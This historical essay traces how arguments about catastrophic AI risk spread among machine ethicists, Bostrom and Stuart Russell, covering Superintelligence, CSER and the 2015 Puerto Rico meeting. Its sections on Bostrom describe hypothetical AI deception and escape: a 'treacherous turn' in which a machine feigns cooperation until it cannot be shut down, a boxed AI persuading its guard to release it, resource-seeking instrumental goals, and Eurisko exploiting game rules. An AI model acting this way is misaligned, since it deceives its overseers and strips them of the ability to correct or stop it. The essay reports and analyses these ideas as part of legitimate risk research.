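Some readers objected that the book had neglected the friendly AI researchers. *Allen Wallach on Friendly AI*, a LessWrong post, quotes Wallach and Allen's published answer. They wrote that two separate groups had formed to make robots safe, the machine ethics community and the people around the Singularity Institute, and attributed the split to different expectations about the pace of AI. They thought Yudkowsky's work on stable goals would obviously be valuable if it succeeded, but asked what other technical thresholds had to come first, and said they would welcome more collaboration. Allen (2011) wrote more bluntly in *The Future of Moral Machines*, "I am skeptical about the Singularity." So by about 2011 the leading machine ethicists knew the rationalists' argument but did not become concerned, mainly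 because they doubted its timing, as computer scientists did.

The two groups did start to engage with each other in print. Moor, who had cited nobody on superintelligence in 2007, helped to edit *Singularity Hypotheses* (2012), a collection with a five-chapter part on concerns about artificial superintelligence. Staff of the Singularity Institute wrote two of those chapters. Yudkowsky wrote one, which appeared with a commentary by Allen. Muehlhauser and his colleague Louie Helm wrote the other, arguing that human values are complex and hard to specify, so machine ethics would have to find a better method before an intelligence explosion. Even an opponent might start from the institute's work: *Robot Ethics*, a university paper on why friendly AI won't work, takes the idea of friendly AI from two of Yudkowsky's technical reports. Machine ethicists had noticed the possibility of superhuman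 machines through Kurzweil, Moravec and the movies, but the rationalists supplied much of the detailed argument about how to control them.

### Killer robots

Ethicists could see the danger of autonomous weapons much more easily. In October 2008 Wallach and Allen reported on their blog that the Pentagon was seeking proposals for teams of robots that could search a building for people. Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield, had been warning about armed robots since 2007. In 2009 he, the philosopher Peter Asaro and two colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, and in 2013 a coalition of human rights and disarmament groups launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots.

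The campaigners argued that a robot can't reliably tell a civilian from a soldier, or judge whether an attack is worth the civilian deaths it will cause. They asked who would answer for a wrongful killing. Asaro argued that a decision to kill requires human judgment, so delegating it to a machine violates the victim's rights even if the machine picks the right target. The campaigners also feared that governments would go to war more readily if they could send robots instead of soldiers, and that rival systems might react to each other in ways nobody had planned.

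This concern owed nothing to the rationalists, and the founders acted on it by changing their work, lobbying governments and helping to bring the issue to the United Nations. One of the worst cases is an accidental escalation between two heavily armed countries, which could kill millions. But the campaigners were mostly worried about stupid machines. Sharkey told *New Scientist* in 2009 that belief in truly intelligent machines was a dangerous myth because it would lead people to trust robots as soldiers and carers.

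### Two philosophers who took up superintelligence

David Chalmers, an Australian philosopher famous for his work on consciousness, published "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis" in 2010. He argued that human-level AI will probably arrive within centuries unless something prevents it, such as a disaster, a ban or a lack of motivation. If people build it by a method they can keep improving, AI beyond the human level will follow. That AI will be better than people at designing the next system, so AI as far beyond the smartest human as that human is beyond a mouse will follow too.

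Chalmers then asked how people could make the outcome good. The LessWrong summary *David Chalmers' "The Singularity: A Philosophical Analysis"* sets out some of the options. An AI+ based on a copy of a human brain would at least begin with something like human values. Programmers might also be able to write friendly values directly into a machine, an idea for which Chalmers cited Yudkowsky. He also considered keeping the system inside a simulated world until people understood it, though he saw that they couldn't learn anything from it without letting some information out.

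Chalmers also connected the question of what a machine would value to a dispute in moral philosophy. If David Hume was right that reason doesn't choose a person's ends, a superhuman machine could have any values at all, but if Immanuel Kant was right that reason itself leads to morality, a sufficiently rational machine might be good without anybody's help. The first step of the case for catastrophic risk depends on something like Hume's view, and any competent ethicist could have seen the connection.

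Chalmers wrote that he had been interested in the idea of a singularity since his student days and first heard the word in 1997, but that an invitation to speak at the Singularity Institute's 2009 summit prompted him to think about it further. He thanked two people connected with the institute for comments, and remarked that academics had largely left the subject to internet forums, popular books and the institute's workshops. He could have written his paper without the rationalists, but he had had the interest and training for more than a decade without writing it before they invited him to speak. His reputation then drew in others, and the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* devoted two issues to replies in 2012.

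Huw Price also became interested in AI risk through a conversation. Price, an Australian philosopher best known for his work on time and physics, was moving to a chair at Cambridge in 2011 when he shared a taxi in Copenhagen with Jaan Tallinn, the Skype co-founder. Price recalled in a 2013 *New York Times* essay that Tallinn told him that in his pessimistic moments he felt he was more likely to die from an AI accident than from cancer or heart disease. Price already knew of Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, but he had never met anyone who found it so pressing, least of all someone with such a practical record in software. Price, Tallinn and Martin Rees then founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk.

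Tallinn's debt to Yudkowsky is clear. After Skype, he came across Yudkowsky's essays, read many of them, wrote to him and talked with him in person for about four hours. He soon began giving money to the Singularity Institute, and he later provided the Cambridge center's seed funding. Rees had worried about catastrophes for longer than either of the other founders and had a much larger public reputation. He had been skeptical about superhuman machines in his book, but in 2008 he wrote the foreword to *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford collection co-edited by Bostrom, with a long chapter on AI by Yudkowsky.

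Without the rationalists, Rees might well have started a center at Cambridge to study engineered pandemics and other disasters, but it's harder to see why AI would have been so prominent there in 2012. Price knew the argument but did nothing about it until he met someone he respected who took it seriously. This is strong evidence that the rationalists moved an established academic to act on a risk he had already noticed, even though he may have needed little from LessWrong himself.

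### The Cambridge Handbook

Keith Frankish and William Ramsey, who edited a handbook of artificial intelligence for Cambridge University Press, gave the ethics chapter to Bostrom and Yudkowsky, although Yudkowsky had no university post or degree. The two had a draft of the chapter, *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, ready in 2011, and the book came out in 2014.

"The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence," by Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, begins with a hypothetical bank whose mortgage algorithm can't see an applicant's race, yet approves fewer and fewer black applicants. An auditor might find that the algorithm uses address information that reveals who comes from poor neighborhoods. But if it is a complicated neural network, it may be nearly impossible to find out why it decides as it does. Bostrom and Yudkowsky ask for algorithms that people can inspect, predict and hold someone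 responsible for, and they complain that such criteria seldom appear in machine learning journals. They wrote this several years before research on biased algorithms became a large field.

The chapter then moves to general AI. The programmers of Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, couldn't predict its moves, or it would have played no better than they did. They could only be confident that its moves tended toward winning. Similarly, the makers of a general AI couldn't check each of its actions in advance, so they would have to verify what it was trying to do. Bostrom and Yudkowsky also argue that its first goals are likely to last. Gandhi would refuse a pill that made him want to kill people, because he doesn't want people to die, and a machine that can rewrite itself would have a similar reason to keep its goals. The chapter ends with the possibility that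 a superintelligence replaces humanity with nothing worthwhile.

The editors could have chosen a machine ethicist. Moor and the Andersons had been publishing for years, and Bostrom and Yudkowsky themselves recommend *Moral Machines* as a comprehensive survey. A machine ethicist could have written a sound chapter about robots in hospitals, perhaps with a brief discussion of Kurzweil. But few academics would write seriously about superhuman machines, and the rationalists and Bostrom's institute did almost all of that work. The editors' choice may reflect that shortage, though one commission can't prove much about a whole discipline, and they may simply have wanted Bostrom, who had an Oxford post and a growing reputation. The chapter still put the argument about extinction into a standard reference work, where students who never read LessWrong could find it.

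### The objection from present harms

The people who came to dominate AI ethics in the late 2010s had little to do with machine ethics. Many were computer scientists, lawyers and sociologists who studied what companies and governments were already doing with AI. In 2018, for example, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial programs that guess a person's gender from a photograph. The worst misclassified 34.7% of darker-skinned women, while none misclassified more than 0.8% of lighter-skinned men.

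Many of these researchers thought talk of extinction was a distraction. The scholar Kate Crawford wrote in 2016 that the loudest voices on superintelligence were affluent white men, who perhaps had nothing else to fear from AI, while biased systems were already harming other people. In March 2023 Gebru, Emily Bender and two co-authors responded to an open letter calling for a pause in AI development. They accused its backers of feeding hype about powerful machines, and wanted regulators to address the exploitation of workers, the taking of data without permission and the concentration of power in a few companies.

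They have good reasons for their position. The harms they describe have identifiable victims, and regulators know how to deal with discrimination in lending or hiring. Nobody could show comparable evidence for the risk of extinction. Companies can also profit from warnings that their products may soon be all-powerful, because the warnings advertise the products and draw attention away from what they do now. A critic can reply that a harm on the scale of extinction deserves attention before it has any victims, and that some measures, such as independent audits, would help with both kinds of harm. The two causes compete only to the extent that the supply of money and political attention is fixed, and the two sides seldom argue about that directly.

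The split was deep by the time ChatGPT appeared. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) describes two often opposing camps in 2023 and says financial interests and competition only partly explain the division. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* analyzes a network of more than 6,000 papers and finds that researchers stick closely to their own side, with only fragile links between the two sides.

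### Could ethics have reached the risk by another road?

Without rationalists, AI ethicists would still have worked on accountability, weapons and the concentration of power. Work on any of these topics can lead to concern about catastrophic risk, though not directly to concern about misalignment.

Accountability researchers study who should answer for the harm an automated system causes. Their work would have produced audits, incident records and demands that companies explain their systems, and people who collected incidents for long enough would presumably have found machines pursuing the wrong objective. But these researchers usually assume that somebody can still correct a system once its fault is found, and people who argue that humans could lose control of AI reject that assumption.

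The weapons campaign had already warned of mass death, but better technology weakens some of its best arguments. If robots are dangerous because they mistake farmers for soldiers, a robot with better perception is safer. Greater capability strengthens the case for misalignment, since a more capable machine is better at pursuing a flawed goal and harder to stop. Weizenbaum held that people should keep some decisions whatever machines can do, and Asaro held a similar view about killing. Those views would hold up better as AI improved.

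Concern about power probably goes furthest toward recognizing catastrophic risk. A government or company with very capable AI might not need soldiers, workers or voters, and critics of today's technology companies could work that out without reading Bostrom. The result might be a permanent tyranny, which most people would experience as a loss of control. But some humans would still be in charge, so the argument doesn't cover the case where the AI's owners lose control too. To cover it, somebody would have had to add the reasoning of Wiener or Omohundro, which was in print and not especially difficult.

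The larger obstacle was that many ethicists didn't believe AI was becoming very capable. In 2021, Bender, Gebru and their co-authors described language models as "stochastic parrots," systems that string words together by statistical pattern without understanding them. ChatGPT and GPT-4 did not change their position in 2023, which suggests that a field led by them would have been slow to worry about extinction. But they might have been less resistant without the rationalist community. By 2023, people associated the idea of extinction risk with a community the ethicists distrusted, which had rich donors and transhumanist roots, and some of the ethicists' criticism was aimed at that community. Some of them might have listened sooner to a computer scientist with no such connections, perhaps one who used the language of prudence found in the 2018 Montreal Declaration, an ethics charter Yoshua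 Bengio helped to develop.

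## Nick Bostrom and Superintelligence

What would have happened without the rationalists depends more on Bostrom than on anyone else, because he was an academic philosopher who drew on many of the same sources as they did. If he would have written *Superintelligence* without them, AI researchers would still have had a serious book about catastrophic AI risk, published by Oxford University Press. Otherwise, the book might have come later, been weaker, or never been written.

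### Bostrom's early work

According to *The Doomsday Invention*, a New Yorker profile (Khatchadourian, 2015), Bostrom joined the Extropians' online discussions in 1996, while he was a graduate student at the London School of Economics. A year later he co-founded the World Transhumanist Association, which was more academic and less libertarian than the Extropians. His doctoral thesis centered on the Doomsday Argument, which uses probability theory to draw conclusions about how long humanity will last.

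He started writing about superintelligence in the same years. A draft by Bostrom (1997) carries the date December 10, 1997, when Yudkowsky was 18 and had no institute. In the published version, Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, estimated the computing power of a human brain:

10¹¹ neurons × 5,000 synapses × 100 signals per second × 5 bits ≈ 10¹⁷ operations per second

Hans Moravec had calculated a figure a thousand times lower from the workings of the retina. If processor speeds kept doubling every 12 to 18 months, supercomputers would reach Moravec's figure between 2004 and 2008 and the higher one between 2015 and 2024. Bostrom thought the software could come from neural networks that learn as a child does, and guessed that neuroscientists might know enough about the brain's learning rules by about 2012. (He later explained that he had only been making the case for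 early superintelligence, and in 2008 he put the chance of it arriving by 2033 below 50%.)

Most of the paper is about timing, but near the end Bostrom writes that people might see superintelligence as a threat to the survival of the human species. He says it is contentious whether programmers could guarantee that such machines would stay obedient, or at least harmless. He expects people to build them even without a guarantee, out of curiosity or for profit. He had therefore noticed the risk by 1998. He thanks five people by name for their suggestions, including Sandberg and the economist Robin Hanson, but not Yudkowsky.

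A message Bostrom sent to the Extropians' list on December 6, 1998, is even better evidence. Yudkowsky had argued that it would be good to let a superintelligent machine choose its own morality. Bostrom replied that a machine could be highly intelligent without having any motivation to act morally, which later became one of the main claims of *Superintelligence*. The message doesn't prove that he changed Yudkowsky's mind, but it makes it hard to believe that he got the idea from the rationalists.

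### What he took from Yudkowsky

Bostrom began citing Yudkowsky a few years later. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom defined an existential risk as one that could wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically limit its potential. He ranked the ways humanity might end suddenly, roughly by probability, and put "badly programmed superintelligence" fourth, after the deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation that somebody switches off.

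Bostrom discussed badly programmed superintelligence in a single paragraph, with an example much like Minsky's. For further analysis, he referred readers to only one work, Yudkowsky's *Friendly AI* from 2001. He also thanked Brian Atkins, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, for comments.

The paperclip machine appears in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Bostrom, 2003), a short conference paper. Two of the paper's ten references are to Yudkowsky. Bostrom cites one for the idea that the machine's top goal should be "friendliness," and the other as preliminary evidence that a machine confined to an isolated computer could persuade someone to release it. Yudkowsky had played the confined machine in a text conversation and persuaded the person guarding it to let it go.

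Yet in both papers Bostrom wanted superintelligence early because he thought it would help people survive other dangers, especially nanotechnology. In 2003 he recommended building it, with great care, as soon as possible. He worried about giving the machine the wrong goal, but he didn't ask anyone to slow down.

*Superintelligence* began as a chapter in a large book about existential risks in general. Khatchadourian reports that Bostrom, who had founded the Oxford institute in 2005, was working on that book around the time of the AAAI panel's 2009 meeting, and that it also had chapters on bioengineering and nanotechnology. Many of those subjects came to seem less compelling to him while the AI chapter kept growing, and he eventually moved it into a new file, which became a separate book. During roughly the same period, he edited Yudkowsky's long chapter on AI for *Global Catastrophic Risks*,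 and the two men drafted their handbook chapter together.

In the acknowledgments of *Superintelligence*, Bostrom thanks several dozen people for discussions, including Yudkowsky, Stuart Russell, Demis Hassabis and the philosopher Derek Parfit. He also thanks a smaller group for especially detailed comments, including Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran Yudkowsky's institute. Bostrom draws most clearly on Yudkowsky in a late chapter on what goal to give a superintelligent machine, where he discusses Yudkowsky's proposal that it should do what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. One reader complains in *Book Review* (2026) that the book relies on Yudkowsky so heavily that it crowds out other important thinkers.

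### The argument of the book

*Superintelligence* opens with a fable about sparrows who decide to raise an owl to protect and advise them. They expect finding an owl's egg to be so difficult that they put off learning to tame an owl until they have one. Bostrom thought AI researchers were making the same mistake.

Bostrom starts with his orthogonality thesis, the claim that almost any level of intelligence could be combined with almost any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at predicting, planning and finding means to an end. Anyone who sides with Kant in the dispute that Chalmers raised will reject the thesis. The thesis implies only that a brilliant machine with a bad goal is possible, so by itself it gives no reason to expect one.

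Bostrom argues that superintelligence could be dangerous because of instrumental goals, which a machine would pursue as means to its other goals. These are largely Omohundro's drives, and they would lead a machine with almost any goal to compete with people for resources.

Khatchadourian's account of Eurisko, a program written around 1981, illustrates how far a machine's strategy can depart from what people expect. Eurisko learned a naval war game by playing 10,000 matches against itself and settled on a fleet of thousands of small, immobile ships, most of them meant to be sacrificed. It decisively beat the human players at a national tournament. After the organizers changed the rules, it won again the next year by sinking its own damaged ships.

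Next Bostrom asks how quickly a machine might pass from human level to far beyond it. He turns Good's intelligence explosion into a simple formula:

rate of change in intelligence = optimization power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimization power is the amount of skilled effort going into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first people supply all the effort. Once the system can do much of the work, each improvement adds to the effort behind the next one. If recalcitrance stays constant while effort grows in proportion to the system's intelligence, that intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises as fast as the system's intelligence, there is no intelligence explosion.

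Bostrom suspected that recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system more intelligent, might be low near the human level. He told Khatchadourian that the brains of a village idiot and a scientific genius are almost identical, so researchers who had struggled for decades to build AI as intelligent as the idiot might match the genius soon after. Yudkowsky had made the same comparison, with Einstein as the genius, in his chapter for Bostrom's 2008 collection.

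A fast rise matters because it could leave one project far ahead of all the others. Ian Hogarth highlights this step in *My notes on Superintelligence by Bostrom* and connects it with older worries about technology concentrating power. Hogarth was a technology investor who later chaired the British government's AI taskforce.

Bostrom's last step is to explain why people might not get a second chance. Suppose a machine has a bad goal but is still weak. If it misbehaves, its makers will shut it down or change it, so its best plan is to cooperate until they can no longer stop it. Bostrom calls the moment when it stops cooperating the "treacherous turn." The makers could then learn very little from good behavior in testing, since a safe machine and a patient dangerous one would behave the same way. He had already written in 2002 that trial and error is useless against existential risks, so this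 part of the argument extended his earlier work on extinction.

Could the makers avoid the problem by choosing the goal more carefully? Much of the book is about why this is hard. The philosopher John Danaher, in a summary for the IEET in August 2014, sets out three ways in which Bostrom thought a machine could fail disastrously:

- In perverse instantiation, the machine achieves its goal in a way nobody wanted. Told to make people smile, it might paralyze their faces into grins.
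- In infrastructure profusion, it turns everything within reach into equipment for some limited task, as the paperclip machine does.
- In mind crime, it harms conscious beings that it has simulated inside itself.

The most important point of disagreement is probably how fast AI will improve. If it improves slowly and many groups have similar systems, people can study failures in weak machines and fix them before building stronger ones. Other critics objected that Bostrom had shown only that a disaster was possible, and that he treated a problem with reward-maximizing machines as a problem with AI in general. Bostrom wrote in the book that many of its points were probably wrong, and added in a note that he didn't know which ones.

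### How people received it

The book came out in Britain in July 2014 and became a New York Times bestseller. In August, Elon Musk recommended it on Twitter and wrote that AI was "potentially more dangerous than nukes." In December, the physicist Stephen Hawking told the BBC that full artificial intelligence could end the human race. Bill Gates recommended the book at a conference in China in March 2015 and asked how people could fail to see what a huge challenge AI posed. According to Khatchadourian, the moral philosophers Peter Singer and Derek Parfit also considered the book important.

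Bostrom probably didn't create all of the concern about superintelligence. Hawking signed a newspaper article about the dangers of superintelligent machines in May 2014, two months before *Superintelligence* appeared. In June, Musk said he invested in AI companies partly to keep an eye on what they were doing. The book gave people who were already concerned something respectable to recommend.

Many AI researchers dismissed Bostrom's warning, mostly because they thought superintelligent machines were far away. Edward Feigenbaum, an emeritus professor at Stanford, told Khatchadourian that it was ridiculous to discuss the subject so early, since AI was "eons away." Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, spoke of a "Frankenstein complex." Andrew Ng, who had served on the AAAI panel, compared the worry to fearing overpopulation on Mars. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier said the debate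 was really about religion. In 2016 the first report of the One Hundred Year Study said that superhuman robots were probably not even possible. BioEdge's *What the experts think of malign superintelligence* used the words "Not much" to sum up the experts' opinion of Bostrom's warning.

Etzioni was more careful than his phrase suggests. He had considered the philosophical questions decades earlier and decided they were too remote to think about productively. He granted that the field would have to face them one day and that he might be wrong about the pace of progress, but he wanted evidence. In *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, Bostrom (2014) complained that some reviewers had misunderstood him on timing, which he considered difficult to predict. He thought preparing for superintelligence might take longer than building it, so a long wait was no reason to delay preparation.

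The evidence about timing was also changing quickly. In October 2014 Tomaso Poggio, an MIT researcher, said that describing an image would be one of the hardest things for a machine, and predicted that the necessary research would take at least 20 years. A month later Google announced a program that wrote captions such as "two pizzas sitting on top of a stove top." Poggio told Khatchadourian that the program didn't understand the images, though he admitted that human intelligence might be the same kind of thing.

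Some established researchers were more sympathetic. McAllester, who had chaired the AAAI subgroup on control, told Khatchadourian that it felt like hubris to claim to be 99% certain that people were safe for the next 50 years. That is closer to concern than anything in Fortnow's account of their 2009 conversation. By March 2015, Stuart Russell was using Bostrom's paperclip example to explain the risk in Quanta Magazine's *Concerns of an Artificial Intelligence Pioneer* (2015).

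Other researchers thought Bostrom was too optimistic about control. At a Royal Society meeting in 2015, an audience member told him that people couldn't even control computer worms and would have to work with advanced AI rather than contain it. Bostrom replied that people tended to think the problem was either hopeless or so easy that it would solve itself, and that both views implied there was no need to make an effort now.

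### Did he describe the wrong kind of machine?

ChatGPT doesn't much resemble Bostrom's paperclip machine. Developers train a language model to predict human-written text and then to be a helpful assistant, but nobody writes a final goal into it. If someone asks it how to make more paperclips, it understands that they don't want the planet destroyed in the process. In 2023 the researcher Matthew Barnett argued on LessWrong that GPT-4's good grasp of human values counted against what MIRI's writers had said about how hard it would be to get those values into a machine. The same objection applies to much of *Superintelligence*.

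It is partly fair. In 2003 Bostrom argued that a friendly machine would keep its goal, but he limited the argument to machines with a clearly identified top goal, and he advised people to build that kind. Oddly, in 1998 he had expected AI to come from neural networks that learn from experience. In between, he began citing Yudkowsky's work on Friendly AI, which was largely about designing a goal system. The rationalists may therefore have drawn him toward a picture of AI that has aged worse than his own earlier one. But he never fully committed to it. Bostrom's *FAQ* (1998), a post to the Extropians' list, allowed for a superintelligence made from a neural network, and AI was only one of the routes he discussed in *Superintelligence*.

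Bostrom's defenders answer that he never expected the machine to misunderstand people. In the book, a machine built to make people happy may know that they don't want electrodes in their brains but put them in anyway, because its goal is happiness as the programmers defined it. Yudkowsky and his colleagues gave Barnett much the same answer. A language model's sensible reply shows that it knows what people want, but doesn't show that a far more capable system would act on that knowledge. Developers also now train these models by rewarding them for completing long tasks, which makes them more like the goal-seeking machines in the book.

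This reply has a weakness. If Bostrom's theory predicts that a weak machine will behave well, then years of such behavior can't count much against the theory, and a skeptic may reasonably ask what evidence would count against it.

### Would he have written it alone?

There is a strong case that Bostrom didn't need the rationalists. He had noticed the risk by 1998 and had separated intelligence from morality in an argument with Yudkowsky. Most of his institute's early money came from outside the community. He was already planning a book on existential risks, and respectable people outside the rationalist community were publishing on the subject. Bostrom (2009) lists serious books by three of them: the philosopher John Leslie, who put the chance of extinction within five centuries at 30%; Martin Rees, who thought civilization's odds of surviving this century were no better than even; and the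 American judge Richard Posner, who called the risk "significant."

Khatchadourian writes that Bostrom's contribution in *Superintelligence* was to bring the rigor of analytic philosophy to a messy collection of ideas from the margins of academia. Many of those ideas came from the Extropians or from older writers such as Good and Vinge, and all of them would still have existed without LessWrong.

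But neither the three books on Bostrom's list nor the one he first planned to write was mainly about AI. The AI chapter took over the book during the years when he was working most closely with the rationalists, who were also a large share of the people he could talk to about the subject. In September 2014, the Swedish mathematician Haggstrom (2014) estimated that the number of researchers working seriously on how to control a superintelligence was barely in double digits, and named Bostrom and Yudkowsky as the two best known. Bostrom seems to have valued their company. He remarks in a note in Superintelligence that the people interested in the problem appear to come disproportionately from one extreme end of the intelligence distribution.

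Bostrom would have had trouble replacing the rationalists with ordinary academics. He told Khatchadourian that the subject had traditionally belonged to cranks, and that academics stayed away because they didn't want people to confuse them with "flaky, crackpot type of things." Without the rationalists, Bostrom might well have finished the broader book, with a long chapter on AI. That chapter would have contained the basic argument, but AI researchers could have ignored it more easily beside chapters on engineered viruses and nanotechnology. The book might also have appeared earlier, since it would have required less new work on AI.

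The rationalists also contributed mainly to the later parts of the book, on what goals to give a machine and how to keep it under control. The claims about intelligence and goals would make a newcomer worry, and Bostrom had those from his own thinking and from Omohundro. The community therefore probably did more to help people who wanted to solve the problem than people who had yet to recognize it.

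Some of the book's keenest readers were rationalists. LessWrong users worked through it in a long series of posts. One of these, *Superintelligence 5*, ends with suggestions for research, such as finding better measures of general intelligence, that draw partly on a list by Muehlhauser. But these readers already accepted most of the argument. The book reached the wider public through a university press and recommendations from Musk and Gates. Musk gave Bostrom's institute $1.5 million in 2015, after the book had come out, so that money can't have helped produce it.

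The rationalists probably relied on Bostrom to reach scientists more than he relied on them. In his article *Nick Bostrom's book Superintelligence*, Yudkowsky calls the book the original book-length introduction to the basics of AI alignment. Slate Star Codex, a blog popular with rationalists, says in its *Book Review* of Russell's *Human Compatible* that *Superintelligence* had previously served as the proof that serious people thought the subject deserved a book. The filmmaker James Barrat had published a book with much the same warning in 2013, after interviewing Yudkowsky and Omohundro, but he had no Oxford post and AI researchers paid his book much less attention.

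## Stuart Russell

Stuart Russell, a British-American computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, was probably the first AI researcher of his standing to campaign publicly about catastrophic risk. He and Peter Norvig, later a research director at Google, wrote *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, the field's standard textbook, so a large share of AI students since 1995 have learned some of the subject from him. His change of mind is easier to follow than most because the textbook's editions show what he was willing to print about the risk when each came out.

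### "What if we do succeed?"

Russell took his first question about the risk from David Lodge's comic novel *Small World*, in which a young scholar confuses a panel of famous literary theorists by asking what would follow if everyone agreed with them. In *Human Compatible: Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell (2019) recalls seeing how to put a similar question to the leaders of AI. They had always wanted to build machines at least as intelligent as people, but had hardly considered what would happen if they did.

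Russell and Norvig ended the first edition of their textbook, in 1995, with a section called "What If We Do Succeed?" They raised the possibility of good and bad outcomes and reached no firm conclusion. Twenty years later, Russell told Quanta Magazine that people in AI hadn't really been thinking about the question, probably because success was too far away. He himself had noticed the risk by 1995, five years before Yudkowsky founded his institute. Science fiction may have prepared him for it. He told de Quetteville in a newspaper interview, *Will AI rule the world?*, that the danger was no great shock because he had read so much science fiction as a child.

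By the third edition, in 2010, Russell and Norvig had much more to say. They listed six risks of AI and gave the first five, which included unemployment and a loss of accountability, a paragraph or two each. They gave the sixth, the end of the human race, three and a half pages. According to the excerpts that MIRI published, they described three ways a system could go wrong:

- It could misjudge the state of the world, as when a missile defense system detects an attack that isn't happening and launches a counterattack that kills billions.
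- It could have the wrong objective. A machine told to minimize human suffering might kill everyone, since people always find a way to suffer.
- It could learn its way into behavior that nobody intended. They considered this the most serious danger and the only one unique to AI.

Russell and Norvig cited Yudkowsky's 2008 chapter for the idea that designers should build in friendliness from the start but expect their designs to have flaws and the machine to change as it learns. They also cited Omohundro's 2008 paper on why even a chess program might need safeguards. They argued that a fixed objective wouldn't be enough, because a very powerful machine built in 1800 with the morals of that time would now be fighting to bring back slavery. But a machine free to revise its morals might reason that if people can kill insects partly because insects have primitive brains, it can kill people, whose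 brains are primitive compared with its own. They called the task one of "mechanism design," a term from economics for writing rules that lead self-interested parties to a good result. That seems to have been their own interpretation of Yudkowsky, who was more interested in the goals of a single machine.

This is good evidence of influence. Russell and Norvig named their sources at the time, and no startling new AI system had appeared. They also picked up both papers within about two years, although it isn't clear which of them found the papers or how. Without the rationalists, they could still have used Good and Minsky, and perhaps Omohundro, so they would probably still have written a shorter version of the passage.

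The third edition also shows how little an argument can accomplish by itself. By 2010, Russell had helped write a clear account of misalignment for students around the world, including an example in which everyone dies. Yet he says he became convinced only later that the problem was important.

### How he became concerned

Russell writes that by 2010 many people had begun to consider that superhuman AI might be a bad thing, but they were "mostly outsiders rather than mainstream AI researchers." By 2013, he writes, he was convinced that the subject belonged in the mainstream and was possibly the most important question facing humanity. He doesn't say who or what convinced him.

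Technical progress is an obvious candidate. Russell writes that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, began to produce dramatic advances around 2011 in speech recognition, object recognition and machine translation, which he regarded as three of the field's most important open problems. In 2015 he was plainly impressed by a DeepMind program that had taught itself in a few hours to play Atari video games better than people, given only the screen and the aim of raising the score. He told Quanta Magazine that if a newborn baby did that, "you would think it was possessed."

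But he doesn't seem to have had the kind of capability shock that later researchers described. In 2019 he still thought that deep learning might level off well short of general intelligence, and that superhuman AI was quite unlikely to arrive in the next few years. He worried because breakthroughs are hard to predict. On September 11, 1933, the physicist Ernest Rutherford told a scientific meeting that anyone who expected to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine." Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist staying in London, read about the speech in the next morning's newspaper, went for a walk and thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Russell concluded that it is foolish to bet humanity's future against human ingenuity. He could have made this argument in 1995, because it doesn't depend on any recent advance in AI.

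Russell had also come into contact with Bostrom and his colleagues. In 2013 he organized a panel on the effects of AI at IJCAI, one of the field's main international conferences, and Anders Sandberg of Bostrom's institute was on it. Bostrom later thanked Russell in *Superintelligence* for discussions. The book came out a year too late to have convinced Russell, but he may well have heard some of its arguments in conversation.

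Russell comes closest to naming an influence in the 2015 interview with Quanta Magazine. He said that over the last few years "the community has gradually refined its arguments" about why there might be a problem, and that he found the argument about the machine's objective the most convincing. He most likely meant the small group of people who worked on the subject, most of whom belonged to Bostrom's institute, Yudkowsky's institute or the circles around them. He could have meant AI researchers in general, but few of them were refining arguments about superhuman machines in those years, and he illustrated the point with Bostrom's paperclips.

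Russell's concern probably had more than one cause. He had asked the question himself, the outsiders had given him a better answer than the one he published in 1995, and deep learning had made that answer seem more urgent. Norvig had nearly the same exposure, having written the same pages and seen the same progress. He went on to support safety research but hasn't campaigned about extinction as Russell has, so some of the difference must be due to the two men themselves.

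### Going public

In November 2013, Russell tried out his ideas on an audience that couldn't damage his career. He spoke at the Dulwich Picture Gallery, an art museum in south London, mostly to retired people with no scientific background. He offered them five candidates for the biggest event in the future of humanity: everyone dies in a catastrophe, everyone lives forever, people learn to travel faster than light, a superior alien civilization arrives, or people invent superintelligent AI. He picked the last because superintelligent AI could help people avoid catastrophes, live forever, and travel faster than light. He then said he expected pandemonium if aliens sent word that they would land in 30 to 50 years, yet predictions of superintelligent AI met with indifference.

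By his own account, Russell publicly committed himself in April 2014 to the view that his field might endanger humanity. A radio network had asked him about *Transcendence*, a film in which activists shoot a Berkeley AI professor. Russell, a Berkeley AI professor himself, went to see it. On April 19, he and three physicists, Stephen Hawking, Max Tegmark and Frank Wilczek, published an article about the film in the *Huffington Post*. It included a line from his Dulwich talk, that success in AI would be the biggest event in human history.

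This was three months before *Superintelligence* came out, so the book's success can't have emboldened him. But he did have allies. Tegmark, an MIT professor, was helping to found the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large risks from technology. Another founder, Jaan Tallinn, had become interested in AI risk through Yudkowsky's essays.

### Puerto Rico and the open letter

The new institute held its first large meeting in San Juan, Puerto Rico, from January 2 to 5, 2015. The organizers excluded journalists and barred participants from repeating one another's remarks without permission, which let researchers discuss an embarrassing subject without being named in the press. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), the scientific committee included Russell, Norvig, the three founders of DeepMind, and Horvitz and Selman, who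 had chaired the AAAI panel. Tallinn, the institute, and the Cambridge center he had co-founded provided the money and organizational support.

About 80 people attended. Russell gave one of the overview talks on the first morning, on the long-term future of AI. Bostrom, Selman, Tallinn and Elon Musk spoke in a session on whether an intelligence explosion was science or fiction, and Yudkowsky and Vinge sat on the panel afterward. The group photograph also shows Ilya Sutskever, later the chief scientist of OpenAI, and two machine ethicists, James Moor and Wendell Wallach. Tomaso Poggio, who had recently expected machines to need 20 more years to describe pictures, is in the front row. In San Juan, the field's leaders heard the case for catastrophic risk from people who believed it, which they had not at the AAAI panel six years earlier.

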